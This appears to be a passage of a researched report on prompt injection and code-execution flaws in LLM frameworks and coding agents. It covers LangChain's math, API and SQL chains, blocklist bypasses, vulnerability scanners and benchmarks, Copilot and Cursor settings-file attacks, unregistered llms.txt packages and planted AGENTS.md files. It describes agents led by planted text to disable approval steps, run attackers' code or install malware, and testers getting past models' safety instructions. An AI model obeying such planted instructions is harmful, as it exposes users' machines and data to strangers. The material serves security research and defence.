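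4. The chain takes the program out of the reply and passes it to exec(), a built-in Python function that runs any Python code it receives.
5. The program prints 259, and the chain returns this as the answer.

The tool doesn't need a full programming language for this sum, but having one lets it answer harder questions. NVIDIA's example is adding the first six Fibonacci numbers, which takes several steps and is easy to write as a short program.

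exec() doesn't check whether a program does arithmetic, and it runs the program with the same access as the application that started it. The security notes for NumPy, a widely used Python maths library, warn that anyone who can freely run Python functions has the privileges of the process running them. If the travel company's server can read the customer database, a program that arrives through the calculator can read it too.

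### Where the trust boundary was

A trust boundary is the point where text that an outsider may have written reaches software that acts on it, so checks belong there. According to NVIDIA, the chain was built on the naive assumption that the template would make the model write only code for solving maths problems. If that were true, everything after the template would be safe.

| Stage | What the design assumed | What was true |
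|---|---|---|
| The user's question | Anyone could have written it | Anyone could have written it |
| The finished prompt | Safe, because the template asks for maths | Unsafe, because it contains the question |
| The model's program | Safe, because it answers the template | Unsafe, because the question can determine what it does |
| The Python interpreter | Runs only maths | Runs whatever the program contains |

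The template is only a request to the model, and other text in the same prompt can override it. The chain therefore needed a check between the model and the interpreter, but it had none. MITRE's public catalogue entry, *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), now classifies the flaw as a failure to make output safe before another component uses it.

NVIDIA's security testers demonstrated the flaw with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time. They entered an instruction instead of a maths problem, the model returned the Python code they wanted, and the chain ran it. Their code only listed the contents of a file, but they noted that nearly any other Python code would have worked. They expected other models to need slightly different wording. They gave no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how reliably the attack would have worked in a particular product.

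### When the attack becomes indirect

The published demonstration was direct prompt injection, because NVIDIA's testers typed the hostile text themselves. If the travel company had connected its public chat box to the chain, a customer could have attacked the company's server in the same way.

The attack can become indirect when an agent uses the chain as a tool. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting langchain package, versions [,0.0.142)* (2023) shows the chain set up as an agent's calculator. In this setup, the agent's model writes the maths question instead of the user, using everything in its context. For the flight assistant, that includes listings and reviews by strangers. If the model passes a stranger's text to the calculator, that text can determine which program the server runs.

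This route is less likely to succeed than typing to the chain directly, because it depends on two model replies. The agent's model must pass on the planted text, and the model call inside the chain must then turn it into the attacker's code. Python's exec() runs whatever it receives, so the last step adds no uncertainty. If the agent's model passed on the text in 30% of attempts and the chain's model produced the code in half of those, the attack would succeed 15% of the time.

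NVIDIA mentions the indirect route in general terms but doesn't demonstrate it, and in Snyk's example the user types the hostile text. In February 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added an assessment to the catalogue entry that lists exploitation as "none". This is weak evidence that nobody attacked the chain, because the chain ran inside other companies' applications and any traces of an attack would be in their separate logs.

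*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang et al., 2024) classifies the flaw as a risk from external tools. The survey divides an LLM system into input, language model, toolchain and output modules, and places external tools in the toolchain module. It cites CVE-2023-29374 as an example of the threat from a tool's unverified output. It explains that feeding information from tools into a model can lead to injection, and that unverified inputs may then result in arbitrary code execution.

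That description fits an agent that passes search results to its calculator, but not NVIDIA's demonstration, in which no outside tool returned anything. The user supplied the hostile text, and the unverified output came from the model. The demonstrated attack begins in what the survey calls the input module, where Cui and colleagues discuss prompts that replace a developer's task with the attacker's. They allow one risk to belong to several modules, so the classification is incomplete rather than wrong. A developer who relied on it alone might check what tools return but still pass user input to the chain unchecked.

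### From the first report to the repair

The flaw was public for more than two months before it had a catalogue number. NVIDIA's account, the catalogue entry and LangChain's log of code changes give this sequence:

- **30 January 2023.** A third party describes the problem in a public issue on LangChain's GitHub page.
- **13 and 17 February.** Two more reports follow.
- **End of March.** NVIDIA, which had found the flaw independently, requests a CVE number because the flaw is severe and LangChain has no immediate remedy.
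- **4 April.** LangChain's developers move the library to version 0.0.131.
- **5 April.** The catalogue publishes CVE-2023-29374, which later receives a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.
- **Later in April.** LangChain replaces exec() in the maths chain with an evaluator called numexpr.

The sources disagree about which versions are affected. The catalogue entry covers LangChain "through 0.0.131", but NVIDIA writes that LangChain had fixed the flaw as of version 0.0.141. LangChain's *Commit Graph* (2023), the log of code changes, shows the move to 0.0.131 one day before the entry appeared. "Through 0.0.131" therefore most likely meant every version so far, not that 0.0.132 was safe, and nobody updated the range after the fix.

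Snyk, which tracks vulnerabilities in software packages, tells users to install 0.0.142 or later, so it counts 0.0.141 as vulnerable. NVIDIA's wording suggests that 0.0.141 already had the fix. It is unclear from these accounts which is right, but 0.0.142 is safe from the original flaw in either case.

The outdated range matters because many companies use automated scanners that compare their installed packages with such records. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an advisory in a database built for this purpose, still listed only versions up to 0.0.131 in May 2026, three years after the repair, and stated that no solution was available. A scanner using that range would miss the vulnerable versions just after 0.0.131, and the advisory would not tell developers with an affected version that a fix exists.

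People were also confused at the time about whether the flaw had been fixed. On 10 July 2023, GitHub automatically alerted a developer whose private project used LangChain to a related flaw in the library. The developer's post that day, *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023), says the April flaw still had no official mitigation, although LangChain had removed exec() from the maths chain about three months earlier.

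### Two related flaws: web requests and database queries

NVIDIA found the same design in two other chains and reported both to LangChain on 20 April 2023. One chain used the model's output to choose a web address and the other used it to query a database, but neither passed it to Python.

CVE-2023-32786 is a flaw in APIChain, a chain that let users query a web API in ordinary language. The model read the API's documentation and wrote a web address, which the application's server then requested. The chain did not check that the address belonged to the API the developer had chosen. NVIDIA showed that a user's text could make the model supply a different address, which the server then fetched.

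This is server-side request forgery, which matters because a company's server can often open pages that outsiders can't, such as an internal staff directory. The catalogue description, reproduced in *CVE-2023-32786* (2023) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds that the attacker could inject content into later tasks. The chain gives the fetched page to a model, so an attacker who uses a direct injection to choose the address can also choose what the model reads next, including a page that contains an indirect injection.

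Miggo's *CVE-2023-32786* lists 0.0.329 as the first repaired version and describes a repair that lets developers limit the chain to approved domains. The catalogue's range of affected versions again stops too early, at 0.0.155. NVIDIA reported that the flaw still appeared to work in version 0.0.193. The domain list is a real check because ordinary software applies it after the model has replied. However, it protects only as far as the approved sites are safe, as Microsoft found when the EchoLeak attack sent data out through an approved address.

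Cui and colleagues cite this flaw too, as an example of a hostile tool provider planting instructions that make a model leak private information. It is a poor example, because the catalogue entry describes an attacker who redirects a server's request and need not provide any tool.

CVE-2023-32785 affected SQLDatabaseChain, which used a model to turn a question into a command in SQL, the language most databases use, and then ran it. A user's text could make the model write a different command, which the database then ran.

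Parameterised queries don't help here, because the model writes the whole command and leaves no fixed part to protect. The developer can still limit the damage by giving the chain a database account with read-only access to a few tables. The July post recommends limited permissions for this reason, but warns that putting such a chain in a product is like giving users direct access to the database.

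NVIDIA's account calls this flaw CVE-2023-32785, but according to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023), the catalogue rejected that number as a duplicate and everyone should now use CVE-2023-36189. MITRE's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023) lists versions before 0.0.247 as affected. GitLab's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023) gives the same limit but still uses the rejected number. Neither entry explains what changed in 0.0.247. NVIDIA reports that LangChain removed the chain from its core library, and that removal may have been the whole fix.

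### The replacement for exec()

LangChain's first repair used NumExpr, a Python library for calculating mathematical expressions quickly. This looked sensible because a calculator needs only expressions, not whole programs. In the repaired chain, as it appears in LangChain's source code from 2025, the model writes an expression such as 189 + 2 * 35 inside a marked block. The chain extracts the expression, passes it to NumExpr's evaluate function along with the values of π and *e*, and returns the result.

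But NumExpr itself relied on another built-in Python function, eval(), which calculates the value of an expression, whereas exec() runs a whole program. A Python expression can include function calls as well as arithmetic, and functions can do almost anything. LangChain's switch to NumExpr therefore still left a route to the Python interpreter, though a narrower one.

The new flaw was catalogued as CVE-2023-39631 on 1 September 2023. According to GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023), it lets a remote attacker run arbitrary code through NumExpr in LangChain 0.0.245. The chain relied on the model to write only arithmetic, and NumExpr evaluated whatever expression it received.

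NumExpr added a check on its inputs in version 2.8.5, and LangChain made installing NumExpr optional from version 0.0.308. LangChain's change meant that fewer applications had the library installed, but it didn't make the chain itself safer.

Four and a half years before LangChain adopted NumExpr, Dobatymo (2018), in *Document that it's not safe to use evaluate() with user inputs*, asked the library's maintainers to warn users of the danger. NumExpr does not deserve all the blame, because it was a tool for scientists working out their own formulas, who had no reason to attack their own computers. According to NumExpr's *Release Notes*, the maintainers added the check because many projects seemed to be using the library on text from users.

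The check also rejected valid input, including names used by the data library pandas, so the maintainers relaxed it in the next two versions. They also added a setting that turns it off. A stricter filter would probably have stopped more attacks, but it would also have blocked more legitimate calculations.

### The move to langchain_experimental

On 31 July 2023, LangChain announced in *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental* a separate package for riskier features. LangChain (2023) explains that the library began as a highly experimental project and that only some of its features had security concerns. The split let developers use the main package without installing the features that ran code written by a model.

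According to the announcement, a model can also produce dangerous output without an attacker. It can mistakenly write code that deletes files. A calculator that runs any program is therefore a risk even in an application that reads no untrusted content.

LangChain wrote that it had moved "all components that raised CVEs" into the new package. That claim seems too broad, because Miggo lists the later fix for APIChain under the main package, and the maths chain was still in that package's source code in 2025.

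Moving the vulnerable chains to langchain_experimental was still a reasonable step because it warned developers which features were risky, though it didn't change what the chains did, and researchers soon found more flaws in that package. NVIDIA suggests that the chains were largely examples of what LangChain could do, and that the flaws affected only services that used them. But people build products from examples, and a developer who adds a calculator probably doesn't expect it to let strangers run Python code.

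### PALChain and its repairs

PALChain, a feature in the new package, also answers maths questions by having a model write Python code. It is named after a research method called program-aided language models. Its first CVE entry, CVE-2023-36258, prompted GitHub's July 2023 alert. LangChain responded by inspecting each program before running it.

According to Palo Alto Networks, LangChain parsed the program and looked for calls to functions on a blocklist, which at first had four entries. It could also reject programs that tried to import additional Python modules. If it found nothing forbidden, the program ran. This check was at the real trust boundary, between the model and the interpreter, but it covered only known dangers.

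Researchers at Palo Alto Networks got past the blocklist and told LangChain on 1 September 2023. LangChain put a warning on the package's download page the next day and later extended the blocklist. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023), dated 9 October, records this flaw as a bypass of the earlier fix.

GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (February 2024) describes a bypass of the second fix, the longer blocklist, in versions of langchain_experimental before 0.0.52. Safety's *langchain-experimental*, a list of the package's known vulnerabilities, includes CVE-2024-38459, which was caused by an incomplete fix for CVE-2024-27444. Versions before 0.0.61 gave access to a Python interpreter without requiring the developer to opt in first. Unlike a blocklist, which is meant to recognise bad code, an opt-in step makes the developer accept the risk deliberately.

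Old advice could leave developers exposed to newer flaws. In July 2024, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting LangChain Gen AI* warned about the October 2023 bypass and listed versions before 0.0.317 as affected. A developer who updated only to 0.0.317 would still have had the flaw published in February 2024, which affected LangChain before 0.1.8. The agency told users to install the latest version, which avoids this problem.

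### The same flaw in a symbolic maths chain

LangChain's developers also repeated the original mistake in new code. On 5 October 2023, five weeks after the NumExpr flaw was catalogued, they added LLMSymbolicMathChain, which handles algebra as well as arithmetic. The chain passed the model's text to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, through a function that uses eval().

GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) records that this allowed attackers to run arbitrary code in versions 0.1.17 to 0.3.0 of langchain_experimental. The entry appeared on 19 September 2024, almost a year after the chain did. As with NumExpr, the developers had chosen a maths library that would evaluate more than mathematical expressions.

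Safety's list includes a variation, CVE-2024-21513, in which the code tried to run eval() on every value it retrieved from a database. Someone other than the person asking the question may have written those values.

### What a safe calculator needs

These repairs failed because they relied on removing the dangerous parts of a general-purpose language. Python offers many ways to do the same thing, and an attacker needs only one that the blocklist misses. A library that looks like a calculator but passes its input to eval() has the same problem.

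The opposite approach is to start with nothing and add only what the task needs. To work out sums such as 189 + 2 × 35, a calculator has to read digits, arithmetic signs, decimal points and brackets. A developer can write a small parser, the part of a program that reads and interprets text, that accepts these and rejects everything else. An attacker could still cause a wrong total, or perhaps slow the calculator down with an enormous calculation, but couldn't make it open a file, because the parser would not recognise such an instruction.

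A calculator like this is less flexible, since it can't answer the Fibonacci question unless somebody adds a feature for it. Asteval, a Python library for evaluating users' expressions without relying on eval(), supports a larger part of Python and blocks known attacks. According to its documentation, it is safer than eval(), but making any program that takes user input perfectly safe is difficult.

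If an application needs the model to write whole programs, the remaining option is to assume that some will be hostile and run them all in a sandbox, away from the company's data and passwords. LangChain's users discussed sandboxing from early on. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes GitHub threads in which they considered a restricted version of Python, a stripped-down container (an isolated package for running software), and WebAssembly, a format for code that can run apart from the rest of the system. The July 2023 post also favoured a sandbox as the long-term solution but cautioned that sandboxes are hard to get right.

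LangChain advises against using LLMMathChain but still provides it in a separate package for older code. LangChain had planned to remove the chain in version 1.0, and had reached version 1.2.15 by April 2026 (LangChain, 2026). The chain's reference page, *LLMMathChain*, now lists its removal for version 2.0.0. The page suggests a replacement in which the model fills in an expression for a calculator tool, such as 551368 / 82. That calculator still uses NumExpr, so a developer who copies it is relying on NumExpr's filter to reject anything that isn't arithmetic.

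## Code execution in other frameworks and in coding agents

Other libraries have had the same flaw as LangChain's maths tool because they also run code that a model writes, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet, search a database or draw a chart.

Vanna.AI is a Python library for asking questions about a database. A model writes the database query, then writes Python code to draw a chart of the results. Early versions ran the chart code without checking it, so someone who could write the question could run their own code on the application's server (CVE-2024-5565). Vanna drew charts by default, so a developer who only wanted answers from a database might not have known that the library was running code written by a model. The maintainer responded by publishing advice to run the library in a sandbox, which leaves each developer to set one up.

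### Taint analysis

Researchers look for such flaws with taint analysis, which marks data from an outsider as "tainted" and follows it through a program. The source is where the data enters. The sink is a function that could do harm with it, such as Python's exec(). A sanitiser is a check in between that makes the data safe. If tainted data can reach a sink without passing through an adequate sanitiser, the program probably has a flaw.

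In the travel company's calculator, the source is the model's reply and the sink is the Python interpreter. A parser that accepts only arithmetic would be a sanitiser, but an instruction in the prompt to stick to maths would not.

Models make the tracing harder. A scanner can follow a visitor's text as an ordinary program copies it from one variable to the next, but a model writes new text, which may repeat its input, depend on it loosely or ignore it. Cheng (2026) sorted these relationships between input and output into classes and found that four of them cover nearly all the cases in which a piece of the prompt doesn't carry over into the output. Using the classes to exclude those cases reduced the code left to examine by an average of 15% in the files where they occurred.

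### LLMSmith: 20 flaws in LLM frameworks

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, built a scanner called LLMSmith and ran it on 11 frameworks, which are libraries for building LLM applications. LLMSmith starts from functions that run code and works backwards through their callers until it reaches a function that application developers use, recording the sequence as a call chain. It doesn't trace how data moves along the chain. This makes it fast (it scanned all 11 frameworks in under a minute), but the researchers had to check by hand whether an outsider's text could travel along each chain.

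The researchers found 51 chains, of which 44 could lead to arbitrary code execution. Many chains began at the same function, so they amounted to 20 vulnerabilities: 19 allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them, and 13 CVE numbers were assigned. The average chain length ranged from two to six functions, depending on the framework, so these weren't subtle mistakes deep in the code.

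The paper describes the flaws as spread across 11 frameworks, but its detailed results list none for AutoGPT, which ran the model's code inside a container instead of directly on the server. The container wasn't complete protection, because other researchers had already found a way out of it. Three of the 20 flaws didn't depend on the model's output, and an attacker could trigger them with a file or a web request.

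The researchers then tested 51 public applications and successfully attacked 17. They could run code on 16, and the other was vulnerable to SQL injection. They could take full control of the server on 14 of the 16. They reported the problems to the developers and did not name the vulnerable applications in the paper.

The attacks succeeded on 17 of the 51 applications, but this one-third rate may not hold for LLM applications in general, because the researchers looked for ones that were likely to have the flaw. Thirteen of the 51 were broken and ten couldn't run code, so the success rate among the remaining 28 was 61%.

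The researchers could identify a protection in only two of the applications that resisted. Both ran the model's code in the visitor's own browser, so a hostile visitor could attack only their own machine. This works well against direct prompt injection, which the study tested. With indirect injection, the visitor is the victim and the code would run in their browser, although browsers limit what code in a web page can reach.

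### AgentFuzz: testing agents while they run

LLMSmith was much less accurate on complete applications. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran it on 20 popular open-source agents, and only ten of the 342 possible flaws it reported were real. The rest were false alarms because an outsider couldn't control the text that reached the sink, LLMSmith had linked the wrong functions, or the developer had already added a check.

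Their own program, AgentFuzz, tests a running agent by fuzzing, which means sending a program many varied inputs and watching what happens. AgentFuzz has a model write ordinary-language requests aimed at each part of the agent that contains a sink. It measures how close each request gets to the sink and revises the promising ones. It reports a flaw only if its test text reaches the sink, so it gives few false alarms.

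AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the 20 agents, with no false alarms. The flaws received 23 CVE numbers according to the paper's summary, but 27 according to a later passage. Testing an agent cost at most $6.90 in model fees on average, so cost should not stop developers from testing their agents before release.

The paper reports that AgentFuzz found 97% of the flaws, meaning 34 of the 35 found by either AgentFuzz or LLMSmith. That percentage doesn't account for flaws that both programs missed. The researchers also reviewed 83 sinks that AgentFuzz had passed as safe, which is better evidence of how much it missed, and found that one was vulnerable. At that rate, the roughly 800 sinks that AgentFuzz passed would contain about ten more flaws, though an estimate from a single case is very uncertain.

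In the case it missed, the agent stored the attacker's text and passed it to the sink only during a later request. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) applies fuzzing to the related problem of flaws that span several tools.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also noticed that developers often put their security rules in the prompt, telling the model to refuse dangerous requests, even where a check in the code would have worked. In 14 of the 34 cases, the researchers had to get past the model's instructions or safety training before they could exploit the flaw, and they succeeded in all 14.

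### TaintP2X: the model's reply as the source

Fuzzing needs a working copy of every application, so it is hard to use on thousands of projects. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang et al., 2026) returns to static analysis, with a full taint analysis that treats the model's reply as the taint source. It lists 97 common functions that call a model as sources, along with 236 sinks. A language model helps find further sources in developers' own functions, then discards paths where no outsider could influence the prompt or where a sanitiser is effective.

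TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws, including the one in LangChain's maths tool. LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz found 7. The comparison is skewed in TaintP2X's favour because neither of the other programs could analyse many of the 35 cases. AgentFuzz, for example, wasn't built to test frameworks.

He and colleagues then scanned 4,772 open-source projects and found 101 suspicious paths in 75 of them. Of these paths, 74 could lead to code or command execution, and the rest could affect files, web requests, emails or a database. By the time of publication, developers had confirmed seven as vulnerabilities and fixed five.

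The number of real flaws among the 101 paths is unclear. In a separate breakdown of the same scan, the full version of TaintP2X flagged 114 items, of which 78 were genuine and 36 were false alarms. Without a language model to discard bad paths, it produced 95 genuine findings and 168 false alarms, so the filter saves a lot of work but misses some real flaws.

TaintP2X flagged only 1.6% of the scanned projects, although all of them called a model and contained a dangerous function. Most such projects apparently don't connect the model call to the dangerous function in a way that the tool can detect.

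### LiLCVE: which flaws need a model

Not all vulnerabilities in AI software involve a language model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers traced how each attack reached its target and checked whether it had to pass through a language model. They excluded 2,772 vulnerabilities as unrelated to LLMs. The remaining 116 form the LiLCVE dataset, released in May 2026. In 41 of these, the attack has to pass through the model, and the other 75 are ordinary flaws in LLM software.

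CVE-2024-11394 affects Transformers, a widely used library for running models. It lets a hostile model file run code when somebody loads it, before the model produces any output. In LangChain's maths tool, by contrast, the attack works only if the model writes the attacker's code. Counts of "AI vulnerabilities" can mislead because they can include both kinds. Ma and colleagues examined an older dataset of 1,229 entries and found only 11 in which the attack had to go through the model.

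They also tested how well AI can repair these flaws, using all 20 pairings of five repair programs with four models. A repair counted only if it blocked every test attack and left the software's normal functions working. The best pairing was the coding agent OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex.

| What happens to the model's output | Flaws in LiLCVE | Repaired by the best pair |
|---|---|---|
| It runs as code or as an expression | 20 | 15 |
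| It runs as a database query | 7 | 2 |
| It selects a tool or supplies the tool's inputs | 7 | 2 |
| It appears as formatted content on a page | 4 | 1 |
| Other software parses it and acts on the result | 3 | 2 |

On average, the 20 pairs repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need a model and 36.6% of the others. Code execution was easier to repair than most other categories, probably because the call to exec() or eval() is easy to find. A repair for database queries or tool calls has to block the harmful ones and let the useful ones through.

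The gap between the two averages may not reflect a lasting difficulty. The best pair repaired 54% of the flaws that need a model and 56% of the others. But OpenHands with DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 41% of the flaws that need a model and 60% of the others. When Ma and colleagues adjusted for one factor at a time, such as the programming language or the severity, the odds of a repair were 40–44% lower for flaws that need a model. When they adjusted for all the factors together, the odds were 22% lower, and they don't report whether a gap that small could be due to chance. None of the four models is among the leading ones at the end of 2026.

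Many of the failed repairs repeated LangChain's mistake with blocklists. CVE-2024-12911 is a flaw in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, that let a model's database command create files on the server. One repair program wrote a filter that rejected any command containing a certain keyword, including harmless queries in which the word was part of a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead used the database's permission system to forbid the dangerous action, however the model words the command.

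### When running commands is the purpose

A coding agent has to run commands to do its job, so a taint scanner would flag every coding agent for its main feature. It is more useful to ask whether the user authorised the command or it came from a stranger's text that the agent read.

Coding agents mostly address the risk of injected commands by asking the user to approve commands and by trusting certain files. Settings files control what the agent may do without asking, and instruction files describe how to work on a project. Both are usually plain text in an ordinary folder. An attacker who can plant text that changes a settings file, or who can supply an instruction file, can give the agent permission or orders in the user's name.

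### Copilot and Cursor: files that control approval

GitHub Copilot's agent mode, which works inside Microsoft's code editors, normally asked the user before it ran a command. But it could edit files in the project without asking, including its settings file, where one setting turned off the approval step.

In August 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text planted in, for example, a source file or web page could make Copilot change this setting and then run commands on the developer's computer. Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code, treated the settings file as a record of the user's choices, but the user had not seen or approved the change. Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-53773 and fixed it in that month's updates. The editor now requires the user's approval before an agent edits sensitive files such as this one.

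Cursor, a rival editor, had a similar gap (CVE-2025-54135). It required approval before an agent edited an existing configuration file, but not before the agent created one. One of these files lists a project's MCP servers, and Cursor starts the programs on the list. If a project didn't have this file yet, planted text could make the agent create it, and Cursor would then run a program the attacker chose.

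Aim Labs, which also found EchoLeak, demonstrated a flaw in Cursor with a Slack message that the agent read through an MCP server. Anyone able to post in the channel could have sent the message. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9.

Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, not attacks on real victims. Both products had an approval step for dangerous actions, but they treated a change to a text file as minor even when that file controlled what would run next.

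### llms.txt: install commands for packages nobody owned

Many software companies now publish a file called llms.txt on their websites. It summarises their documentation for AI agents and often includes the commands for installing a product. An agent that needs the product reads the file and runs the commands.

In 2026, researchers at Pandex, an Israeli startup, checked these files on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Of the 8,265 files, 120 pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered, according to the account reproduced in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026). Some names were misspelt or out of date. Anyone who registered one could decide what the agents would install.

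The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded harmless packages that did nothing but report back when they ran. A report arrived from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. Without that record, the reports would be weak evidence, because security firms automatically install new packages to inspect them.

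Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives different numbers for the same research: 8,565 files, 237 references and a first report after four minutes. Only the file counts conflict, since one file can contain several references and four minutes is within an hour.

The agents trusted the company's own documentation, and no person or program checked who owned the package before it ran. In a remark quoted in the comments below Schneier's post, Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, explains that this differs from prompt injection because the instruction can be honest and come from a real company, and becomes dangerous later, when somebody else claims the package's name. A model that ignored every planted instruction would still install the package, because the user wants the product and the company's website gives the command to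 install it.

The test ran harmless code, which the researchers controlled, on real company networks. They also found one case in which somebody had already used the method with malware. Neither Schneier nor Tom's Hardware identifies anyone who installed the malware.

No single update can fix this, because the errors are in other companies' files. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that the researchers want companies to start by correcting their own documentation. That would help, but the documentation would need correcting again whenever a package changed its name. An agent could also check whether a package is new or has an unexpected owner before installing it, which would protect users from files that nobody has corrected.

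### AGENTS.md: a planted instruction file

Developers use a file called AGENTS.md to tell coding agents how to work on a project, such as which tests to run. Codex, Cursor and other agents read it when they start in the project's folder. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has read AGENTS.md when CLAUDE.md is missing, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

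On 22 October 2026, the security firm Forever Security reported that it had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package. According to the firm's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the computer's Downloads folder that looked like ordinary engineering notes. Nobody at the firm or the customer knew how the file had got there.

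The firm suspects the file came from a website. A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval and can choose its name. Operating systems warn users before running a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger the warning. If a user later starts a coding agent in that folder, the agent treats the file as part of the user's project.

Forever Security reproduced the attack on its own machines with Codex and Claude Code. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, according to VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). About half of the firm's customers had run an agent in the Downloads folder, and Claude Code alone accounted for more than 1,300 of those sessions.

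The planted file was real, not a laboratory demonstration, but Forever Security blocked the installation before any code ran, so the compromise did not succeed. The firm showed that a website could have delivered the file but did not prove that one had. All the figures come from the firm's own tests and customers. It sells monitoring for AI agents, and its customers may use agents more than most companies do.

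Forever Security writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is working as designed. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) advises users never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they don't control, and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run. This is good advice, but it depends on every user remembering it.

The claim that there is nothing to patch seems too strong. An application could ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder, or ask before following one that has appeared in a folder since the user last worked there. Visual Studio Code already prompts users in a similar way about settings files. Some users would approve the file without reading it, but they would at least know it exists.

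## How often injected instructions succeed in tests

A single demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but a company deciding whether to give its assistant an email tool also needs to know how often such attacks work. Researchers estimate this with controlled tests. Published success rates for leading models range from zero to nearly 100%, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers calculate the rates differently.

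### How a test is built

To test the flight assistant, researchers would simulate its tools, so that no real email goes out, and prepare four things:

1. A user task, such as finding the cheapest return flight to Oslo and emailing it to the traveller's sister.
2. A planted instruction in one of the search results, asking for the traveller's bookings to go to a stranger.
3. A check for the attacker's goal. A program searches the assistant's tool calls for an email to the stranger's address.
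4. A check for the user's task. Another program looks for an email to the sister with the right fare.

The researchers also run the task without the planted text. Suppose the assistant completes the traveller's task in 80 of 100 of these runs. With the planted text, it emails the stranger in 8 of 100 runs and completes the traveller's task in 70. The attack success rate is 8%, and the planted text has also lowered the task completion rate by 10 percentage points. Without the fourth item, an assistant that refused to use any tools would get a perfect score.

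Researchers combine the two checks in different ways. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a human competitor's attack counted only if the agent completed both the attacker's task and the user's, while automated attacks only had to make it complete the attacker's task. The stricter rule produces a lower success rate from the same behaviour, but the attacks it counts are ones the user is less likely to notice.

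### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

Two benchmarks from 2024 established much of this method. One of them, InjecAgent, has 1,054 test cases. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that GPT-4, running as an agent that alternated reasoning with tool calls, followed the planted instruction in 24% of these cases. InjecAgent puts the planted instruction in the result of the first tool call and words it in only one style.

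AgentDojo groups its tasks into suites and pairs a user task with an attacker's task from the same suite. Its simulated environment automatically checks which of the two the agent completed. Researchers can add their own attacks, so it has probably stayed useful longer than a fixed list of attack texts would have.

The 24% figure is out of date. In the MCPTox tests, even a small model from 2025 almost never followed InjecAgent's injected instructions, so a very low score on them no longer shows that a model is robust. Neither benchmark covers coding agents or agents that operate a computer through its screen, or checks whether the agent's final answer would alert the user.

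### Where in the task the instruction appears

Rashidi's May 2026 study tested whether the position of the planted text affects how often the attack succeeds. It used 20 invented office scenarios, each solvable with three tool calls, and put the text in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth call. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 60% when the text was in the first result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third, and 0% in the fourth and fifth.

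This looks as though the model became more resistant as it worked, but in most of the later runs it never read the text. It often finished the task after one or two calls. Rashidi's counts make it possible to separate the two effects:

| Tool call carrying the text | Runs in which the model reached it | Runs in which it followed it | Share of those reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 | 12 | 67% |
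| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

Some decline may remain among the runs that reached the text, but seven runs are too few to tell. Rashidi suggests that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks. That is correct for these 20 short tasks, but cleaning only the first result would be a poor defense for an agent that reads fifty documents in a row.

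Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the planted text at any position. But at the first position, it called no tools in nine of the 20 runs, so it never saw the attack. In the other 11, it used at least one tool and didn't follow the text.

Rashidi also compared four styles of wording on GPT-4o-mini. The least successful style worked in 5 of 20 runs (25%) and the most successful in 15 of 20 (75%). If wording made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so wording probably does matter, and a benchmark with only one style may badly misjudge a model. Rashidi describes the range as not statistically significant, but compared each style only with the one that scored 60%.

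### The public competitions

In a red-teaming competition, people attack a system with its maker's permission to find weaknesses. The security firm Gray Swan has run two large competitions for AI agents, working with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Unlike a fixed list of attacks, human attackers can try new ideas when old ones fail.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier competition. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect attacks had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest for actions that the agent's rules prohibited, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

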